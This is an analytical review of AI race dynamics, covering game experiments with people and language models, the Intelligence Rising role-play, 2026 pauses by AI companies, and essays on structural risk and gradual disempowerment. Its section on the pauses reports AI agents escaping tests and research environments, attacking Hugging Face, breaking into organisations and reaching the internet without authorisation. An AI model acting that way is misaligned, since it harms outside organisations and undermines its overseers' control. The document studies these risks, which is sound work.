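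As evidence about companies, the experiment is most useful as a warning against assuming that developers adjust their precautions smoothly to the size of the risk. Most race models assume this, but the players hardly reacted when the risk rose from 60 to 90 percent. However, the prize was worth £2 and the session took about 20 minutes. A company with a legal department and billions at stake would probably study that difference more closely. A real company also has to estimate its risk, whereas the game displayed it on the screen. Players couldn't talk, make an agreement or stop the race, so the experiment provides little evidence about treaties between states or voluntary pacing.

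### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, whose authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, puts language models into the same race. The two-player version uses the same payoffs, prize, stopping rule and setback rule as the human experiment. The main comparison covers seven models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, three versions of Gemini Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most are smaller, faster versions of their makers' systems, although the title calls them frontier models. Each model played against a copy of itself.

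Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was closest to the human rate of 56 percent.

The models also differed in how their rate of Unsafe choices responded to the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | People (from round 2) | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
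|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, so its average of 33 percent is not representative of any of its races.

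GPT-5.4-nano's individual races differ from people's, although the model looks like a good stand-in for people in this table. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of 760 human and AI players into 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among the human players, but more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of them. The other models varied far less than people did. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Using one of these models to simulate an industry would produce a set of near-identical companies.

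People's choices depended most on the rival's last move, and Claude Sonnet 5's did too. GPT-5-nano's choices depended mainly on who was ahead and hardly at all on the rival's last move.

### Personas and larger races

The researchers also added a description of the company's executive to the prompt, at six levels from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, risk preferences measured with gambles before the race had practically no relation to Unsafe play. The two results aren't comparable, because the description works as an instruction to the model, while the gambles measured an attitude the players already had.

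*Humans Are More Diverse* extends the race to three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither result shows a steady effect of more competition.

The larger races also change the payoffs. If k of N companies are Safe, the formula adds up their speeds as

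D = k + 1.5(N − k).

A Safe company then earns 4/D − 1 in that round, and an Unsafe one earns 6/D. With two companies, the payoffs are the same as in the human experiment. With five, if all are Safe, each loses 0.2 units in the round, because they split the same market five ways but each pays in full for its precautions. If all five are Unsafe, each earns 0.8. A change in behaviour between races of different sizes could therefore come from the payoffs, the number of rivals or the longer prompt.

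The effect of position was inconsistent in these races too. Without a persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With a risk-loving persona, the figures were 63 and 50 percent. The researchers suspect that the reversal comes from selection, since choosing Unsafe often tends to put a company in the lead. The same problem affects the human data.

### Can the models follow the game?

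A language model can return a valid choice without understanding the race. To check for this, the researchers asked a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, questions about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a round. But it correctly worked out how a round changes the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 percent of the time.

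The wording also affected choices. When the researchers told the race as a story about technology, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk. Other stories with the same rules led to Unsafe rates of up to about 33 percent.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and old compared with Claude Opus 5, and may well have made mistakes that the newer models wouldn't make. *Humans Are More Diverse* has no equivalent test for the seven models in the main comparison, so it is unclear how many of their choices reflect strategy. The study describes its findings as exploratory and limited to the tested models, prompts and settings.

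The language-model experiment can't show how firms or states behave. Its results would matter more directly if companies began to let language models decide how fast to develop AI or how much to test it. Such a company would have to worry about which model it chose and how it worded the prompt at least as much as about the incentives in the race.

### Role-play with governments and companies

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In a typical game, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team decides how to divide its AI research and can take two further actions of any kind, from signing a treaty to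 blockading Taiwan. It can keep these actions secret. The race leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. The players came from university classes, think tanks, insurers and AI companies. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to know and care about AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked on AI development or governance. The players were far better informed than the volunteers in the online experiment, but they weren't the people who would make these decisions in a crisis.

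In *Intelligence Rising*, unlike in the online game, one unsafe system is enough to cause a disaster for every team. Each team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe. No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone could build the most advanced AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that those games often went better.

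Several other patterns recurred:

- Companies told governments that safety was important, but often put it off until the last moment.
- Teams stole each other's research, which could wipe out a lead late in the game.
- Players split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own companies.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one team broke it.
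- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

### How much of the story came from the designers?

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided how the players' free-form actions turned out, and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this let them push the story in particular directions. Besides doing research, they wanted to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

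Some of the recurring patterns came partly from the rules. The designers set AI progress to be faster than they expected, and made companies race ahead unless governments took the initiative, so it is unsurprising that governments in the game usually reacted too late. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra tests representing Congress or the courts, which helps to explain why nationalisation seemed easier in China. The finding that China behaved fairly cautiously is largely based on how American and European players imagined Chinese leaders would act.

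The rules could also encourage cheating. After a treaty, the facilitator might ask each team in secret whether it would comply or try to defect, which reminds the players that defection is possible. In the dynamic models, the threat of a later race enforces bargains, but a workshop has to end, so players on the last turn don't face that threat. Unsafe AI in the game also harms no real company or population. Some players may have cheated out of curiosity.

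The evidence comes mostly from the facilitators' memories. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. An independent researcher, who joined them as a co-author, led a session in which they compared and grouped their recollections. They had regularly exchanged experiences before that, so their views aren't independent. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that something happened often, they usually have no count to support it, and even an exact count would only show how often it happened in the game, not how likely it is between real states.

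Role-play is better suited to finding moves that a modeller has left out. Theft and military attack hardly appear in the formal models, yet informed players kept thinking of them. In the 2013 model, a large lead makes the race safer when capabilities are public, but in *Intelligence Rising*, a lead large enough to let the front-runner be careful could also provoke an attack.

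## What the behaviour of AI companies shows about the models

AI companies have far more at stake than a volunteer playing for £2 when they choose between speed and safety. Several slowed or stopped some of their work in 2026, so that year provides a rough test of the models. The test requires an observable proxy for each quantity in the models.

### Measuring a real race

| In the models | Observable counterpart | What the public can see |
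|---|---|---|
| Safety level | Testing time before release; staff and computing power for safety | Launch dates, but seldom when testing began; scattered staff figures |
| Speed gained by cutting safety | Time and computing power that a precaution costs | A few estimates by the companies themselves |
| Value of being first | Market share and revenue after an early launch | Revenue and share prices, which depend on much else |
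| Enmity | Statements about what a rival's success would mean | Many statements, hardly any numbers |
| Perceived risk of disaster | Surveys and leaders' own estimates | Surveys of researchers; occasional remarks by leaders |
| Knowledge of rivals | Gap between internal and public models | What companies and invited evaluators publish |

Testing time is an imperfect measure of a safety level because it measures effort, and a company may test for longer simply because its model is more dangerous. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Perhaps Anthropic is unusually careful, or perhaps any developer would have hesitated to release such a capable model. To find out which, one would need to compare Anthropic with a second company that had a similar model, and to know when both models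 finished training.

Staff numbers are also hard to interpret. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 people to follow. Outsiders can't calculate what share of the company's effort goes to this work without knowing how large each group was before the move.

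OpenAI's new monitoring of its models increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is the one usable figure for how much a precaution burdens a developer. If progress is proportional to computing power, a developer that switched the monitoring off would progress at most 1.2 times as fast. In Han and colleagues' model, a speed advantage of 1.2 puts the dilemma zone between disaster probabilities of 0.17 and 0.72, compared with 0.33 and 0.78 for an advantage of 1.5. The gain from dropping every precaution must be larger, since OpenAI also reports that securing its research environments significantly delayed its research.

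The value of being first is harder to isolate. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months, but he didn't say what the lead was worth in revenue. Share prices aren't clear evidence either. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on November 30, when Amodei announced a delay to the next model, but as Tech Trenches points out, a large stock index was adding the company that day, which forced funds to buy. Investors could also read about the delay in Anthropic's prospectus a month earlier.

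Enmity seems to depend on the rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic wants other companies to copy his company's safety practices, but writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. The 2013 model's single level of enmity therefore wouldn't fit Anthropic. Such statements are poor evidence of enmity, though, because a dangerous rival also gives companies a convenient argument against limits on their own speed.

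On perceived risk, Amodei believes that the right choices can make the chance of disaster very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Two developers with these beliefs would behave differently in the same race, so a developer that moves fast may be optimistic about the risk rather than especially competitive.

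For the dynamic models, the most important measure is the gap between companies' internal and public AI systems, but a late release doesn't prove secrecy. METR put an early version of Mythos on its public chart of AI capabilities in May, before the general release. Evaluators with inside access could measure this gap better, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give them that access. Zvi Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has yet provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

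### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version's commitment to temporarily stop training more powerful models if the company's safety measures fell behind. Anthropic released version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

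This is close to what some of the models predict. In the 2013 model with public information, the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader stops at some distance above the safety threshold, while a firm that is behind always races.

Their firms care only about profit, but Anthropic gives a different reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. A developer in the 2013 model can want to beat a reckless rival for the same reason. A profit-maximising firm and a firm worried about safety could therefore adopt the same rule.

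The change was also smaller than it looks. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people easily got the impression that the commitments were binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

GovAI reports another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This matters to anyone who uses company statements as data, because a company's official view of its own risk may depend on what that view would oblige it to do.

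### The pauses

| Month in 2026 | What the company stopped or delayed | What came before | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The same attack, and evidence about Astra's hacking ability | Until August 28 |
| August | Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Its models broke into three organisations | Several weeks |
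| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised safety concerns | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of August 18, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of this attack and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and held back its largest run. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

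Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models on July 30. On August 31 it reported in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1. By then it had also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to OpenAI researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

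Anthropic's November delay affects pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down alone only if the shared danger is severe. In the models by Han and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues, a developer may also hold back because it would bear the loss itself. The August and September pauses look more like the second case. The industry survived the break-ins, but they exposed the companies responsible to repairs, complaints and embarrassment.

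### Did rivals slow down too?

None of the pauses clearly led a rival to slow down in return. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies in August. Anthropic paused some training that month, but it was dealing with its own break-ins. Amodei also urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Even a purely selfish firm might do so if, as in Choi and colleagues' model, it can learn from a similar rival's release. Two companies that slow down in the same month may therefore have learned the same lesson without making any bargain.

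On September 22, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Launches take a long time to prepare, so this doesn't show that Anthropic sped up, but there is also no sign that it held back. OpenAI's decision to resume seems to have depended on repairs, whereas a developer pausing as part of a bargain would also have considered what its rivals were doing.

On November 30, OpenAI responded to Amodei's announcement within hours with an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

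Rivals have been more willing to agree with each other in public. Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who supported Amodei's September call for pacing. But Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in which companies would lose no commercial advantage, so their support, like Hassabis's earlier answer about a pause, doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed evaluations and shared standards but said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation.

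OpenAI copied one of Anthropic's precautions by also promising to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei calls such imitation a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. If he is right, some precautions help a developer to compete, whereas in nearly all the models safety is purely a handicap. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, though, and admitting an evaluator delays a company much less than a pause would.

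### What a short pause can prove

The racing models are consistent with a company briefly delaying its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In Gan's race between three labs, a lab that arrives six weeks late reduces its chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to 31.1 percent. The prize makes up half of what the lab expects to gain if there is no disaster, so this lowers its expected payoff by about 3.4 percent, and waiting itself brings the loss to about 3.7 percent. The lab breaks even if the delay raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 25 to 26 percent.

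That is roughly what a delay of this length achieves in the model. Each lab has chosen the speed at which a little more delay would neither help nor hurt it, so a six-week pause has almost no net effect on it. The 2026 pauses therefore rule out only a crude version of the theory, in which competition prevents any voluntary slowdown. A year's delay would be much stronger evidence against the theory, because it would hurt a racing lab far more.

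Anthropic's waiting period is a better comparison. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on the capabilities of later models. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days in similar circumstances. So he would accept a delay four to six times as long if rivals had to accept it too. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors.

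The models predict a gap of this kind, and nothing else in the companies' conduct in 2026 fits them so closely. The comparison isn't exact, because the proposed law would apply to AI models much more capable than their predecessors, while Anthropic's rule covers any model that advances the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, and he may lengthen the wait. A company can also have selfish reasons to want a strict law. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

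### Repairs, lawsuits and reputation

The same pauses could have other causes, and each should leave different traces:

- A company that is repairing a security failure should stop after an incident and resume when the repairs are done. OpenAI's September pause fits this almost perfectly.
- A company that fears lawsuits or regulators should concentrate on the conduct that could get it into trouble. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and some of them might seek damages.
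- A company that is protecting its reputation should announce its restraint widely, and choose restraint that costs it little.
- A company that is responding to competition should pause for longer when it has a large lead, and go back to full speed if rivals don't follow.

These causes overlap. According to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI's own rules required stronger safeguards before work on Astra could continue, so the company was partly following a published policy when it slowed down in August. Outsiders also need to know which of a company's policies applies. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's AI safety law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

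Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to explain. Amodei said there was no incident to repair. The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on November 9. Tech Trenches sees the delay as publicity and objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But the October 26 prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes the schedule really changed. An invented delay is therefore unlikely, but Anthropic's reason for waiting is still unclear.

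Commercial pressure works against all of these motives. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over five years, which they will have to earn back.

### Records that would allow a test

Outsiders could distinguish between these explanations if companies kept, and eventually published, a few records:

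- the planned and actual dates on which they started training a model, finished it, began using it internally, completed safety tests and released it,
- the shares of computing power that went to capability research, safety research and customers,
- the results of their best internal model on the same tests as public models, month by month,
- the reason for each delay, written down when they made the decision.

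Planned dates are especially important, because without them nobody can measure a delay. An auditor of the kind promised under the White House Accord could keep the dates confidential until they were no longer commercially sensitive. The auditor would also have to be credible. Mills reports concern about close ties between some evaluators and the industry, and METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, said in October that they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for flaws they had found.

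With such records, researchers could check whether companies test for longer when they are further ahead, and whether their internal progress slows after a rival publicly pauses. Pauses forced by security failures would be particularly useful for estimating the value of a head start. A rival's progress doesn't cause such a failure, so a later fall in the paused company's market share would partly reflect the lost time. Customers might also leave because of the failure itself, and researchers would have to separate the two effects. That would probably take several years of records, because there are only a handful of companies at the frontier.

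## Essays on structural risk and on the race framing

Records like these would show how companies respond to competition, but they would be less useful for studying harm that no single company causes. Essayists have discussed the possibility of such harm since at least 2019, mostly without equations. Other writers accept that competition can make developers careless, but deny that the United States and China are in a race from which neither can withdraw.

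### Neither accident nor misuse

In 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse by people with bad motives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this leaves out harm that arises from the situation people are in. Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to start and spread the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered.)

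Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this structural risk, and they think AI and people's incentives influence each other. For example, if AI helped one country track another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. Even a purely defensive government would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and any resulting war might involve no AI at all.

Incentives can also change how people build AI. An Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

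Like the developers in the race models, these engineers gave up safety for performance, or at least for the appearance of it. But part of the competition was inside one company, and the models treat each developer as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list such "nested games" among the things their model leaves out. The crash was a product of competition, but it was also an accident and the result of a careless decision. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, warns more generally that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

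AI's effect on incentives is harder to fit into the models, because they take incentives as given. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI makes competition more like a winner-take-all contest and whether it creates new trade-offs between safety and performance. These questions correspond roughly to two parameters in the 2013 model, enmity and the importance of capability. The model shows what happens at each value of these parameters, but not how AI would change them.

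Zwetsloot and Dafoe also assume that, in many situations, changing one person's or organisation's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. In the 2013 game's two-developer example with no information (enmity 0.5, importance of capability 0.4), this holds if one developer becomes more careful in secret, but not if its rival can see the change and rely on it. Both developers initially choose a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.60. If one switches to total safety without the other finding out, the less careful developer wins every time and the probability stays at 0.60. If the other learns of the switch before it chooses, its best reply is to raise its own safety level to about 0.9, and the probability falls to about 0.08.

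### When it doesn't matter who takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. In one, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Competitive pressure to produce keeps the web going. Critch calls such a process "robust agent-agnostic" because it is "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts". He considers wars and economies the obvious examples.

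The evolutionary models come closest to this idea. In the dilemma zone, unsafe development takes over regardless of which developers started out safe. If a scrupulous developer replaced an unsafe one, imitation would soon return the whole population to unsafe development. However, a careless developer in the main version of those models endangers only itself, whereas Critch's companies destroy everyone.

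One reader of the essay asked at what point an automated company that served its shareholders would begin to act against their interests. The hazard externality suggests that a company could do what its shareholders want in every decision and still use up something they share with everybody else, such as a habitable environment. The shareholders might want all companies to stop, but see no point in stopping theirs alone.

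*The polarity problem draft* argues that a world with several powerful AIs tends to be safer than a world with one. This doesn't necessarily contradict Critch, because the draft is about AIs that strategically seek power, while Critch's stories don't depend on any one system seeking power this way. Several power-seekers could be safer than one even if competition among obedient systems were also dangerous.

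### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include in a list of catastrophic risks. Each AI system does what its users want, but competition and failures to coordinate lead people to rely on AI more and more, and each step transfers a little power to it. In the end, the systems that run society no longer respond to human feedback or control. For example, a bank that lets AI approve its loans can undercut a bank that pays people to do it. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them.

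The incentive is the same as in the race models, since each bank keeps the savings from automation and shares the loss of human control with everyone else. But the 2013 model ends when the winner switches on its AI, and an AI that works counts as a success however much power people later hand over to it. A race in which every developer chose total safety would therefore have a disaster probability of zero in the model and could still end in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

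Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this as an argument against racing. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI act as its designers and users intend, would by itself remove only one of their five risks, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse of aligned AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that wears down society's ability to respond, and gradual loss of control. If the risks were independent and each had a 5 percent probability, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 23 percent, and solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19 percent. The real risks may be linked, however. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that learning that misaligned AI couldn't take over might make catastrophic misuse more likely.

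### What a model of gradual loss would need

A model of this process would have to cover years of AI use instead of ending when somebody wins the race. It would also need a variable for human influence, and institutions that weaken as that influence declines.

Here is an invented example. Let H be the share of important decisions that people could still reverse. It starts at 1. Each of 100 companies can hand part of its decisions to AI every year, and if all of them do so, H falls by 5 percent a year:

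H = 0.95ᵗ after t years.

A company that automates earns 3 percent more that year and lowers H by only about 0.05 percent, so every company automates. If governments can make companies reverse course only while H is above one half, nobody can restore H once it drops below that level in the fourteenth year. Nothing dramatic happens that year, so a model that counted only sudden disasters would show no risk.

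If a law slowed the handover to 2 percent a year, H would reach the same point in the thirty-fifth year. The delay would help much more if people used it to build institutions that still worked at a lower H, so a useful model would have to include this possibility.

Among existing race models, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* looks the easiest to adapt. It has no finish line, and a modeller could make its safety threshold rise more slowly as human influence declines. Giving the public a payoff would be harder. Roussel and colleagues suggest extending their model to races that continue after the first superintelligence. That would remove the finish line but wouldn't add a measure of human influence.

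### Payoff rankings for two states

The games in the dispute about national racing are much simpler. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma that represents the case for racing, then revise it three times. The first two revisions bring it to the border of a stag hunt. The third raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate could work on safety together and verify each other's compliance. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also arrive at a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

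| Ranking | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing, as its critics present it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Certainty |
| Cooperation is also worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 3 |
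| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 9 |

The last column shows the minimum probability of the rival holding back at which a state does at least as well by holding back too. If the rival holds back with probability p, Katzke and Futerman's payoffs make holding back worth 10p on average and racing worth 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/9.

(Their printed table gives these payoffs only if the column player's number comes first. In the usual order, a state that held back alone would get 2, holding back would be dominant and there would be no dilemma. Their text makes it clear that they mean the version shown here.)

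Arguing that a race would be terrible for everyone isn't enough, as the second row shows. A state might agree and still race because it expects a payoff of 4 if it races alone and only 3 if neither side races. Critics of racing have to reverse the order of those two payoffs.

### The premise in dispute

The model by Roussel and colleagues shows what that order depends on. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, and it loses C in a disaster. If the winner has raced, the risk of disaster is 15 percent. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely.

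Suppose the states are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. About 39 percent of its wins are therefore wins it gained by racing. Each win also carries a 15 percent risk of losing the prize and suffering a disaster. Racing alone therefore pays if

0.39 × W > 0.15 × (1 + C),

which means that C must be below about 1.6.

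If the rival is racing, a state that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, and pausing is worthwhile only if C is above 8.9. The model's formulas give these outcomes:

| | Low C | Middle C | High C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | Below 1.6: both race | 1.6 to 8.9: both race or both pause | Above 8.9: both pause |
| One state well ahead | Below 1.4: both race | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, laggard races | Above 3.6: both pause |

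In the second row, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both do the same thing, and 62 percent if it pauses alone. It can pause alone and still probably win, but doing so makes the laggard more likely to win than if both had paused.

If a government thinks that subjection to its rival would be as bad as losing control of AI, then W is 1 and C is 0. Between equal states, a state gains by racing alone at a 15 percent risk of disaster, and this holds until the risk reaches about 50 percent.

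Katzke and Futerman accept almost exactly this valuation, because they assume that states care most about their own survival. In their example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If China also had a 10 percent risk of losing control, holding back would have exposed humanity to a risk of only 2 percent, a fifth of the risk from building.

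They still conclude that racing is irrational, for two other reasons. They think a race is dangerous because a rival might attack, the AI might escape control, or the few people who controlled it might overthrow their own government. They also assume that a pact would stop both states from building superintelligence, so that neither has to lose. In their example, the United States would hold back if a pact cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20 percent to below 10 percent.

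The critics therefore disagree about why racing is a mistake. Roussel and colleagues rely mainly on the claim that disaster is much worse than losing, while Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on the claims that disaster is likely and a pact is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, racing alone stops being worthwhile at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

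### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, and he feared that a dictatorship could use it to rule permanently. He also argued that a large American lead would help with safety, because the United States could use part of it for extra alignment work. The models give this last point some support, since a large lead can make the leader more careful in both the 2013 model with public information and the model by Roussel and colleagues.

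Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that the United States would have to build this lead without provoking a preventive war, and then choose to use it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. An American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman add that if rivals' spies can steal the leader's research, the leader won't stay far ahead, and if they can't, the rivals have more reason to attack.

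Advocates of racing also fear what happens if the more careful side stops. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward superintelligence. A rival could also be dangerous without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A pact between two governments wouldn't necessarily bind programmes in other countries.

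Some reasons to develop AI quickly are unrelated to China. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and each year of delay postpones those benefits. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study, and perhaps to help with the research. If so, a slowdown would also delay progress on safety.

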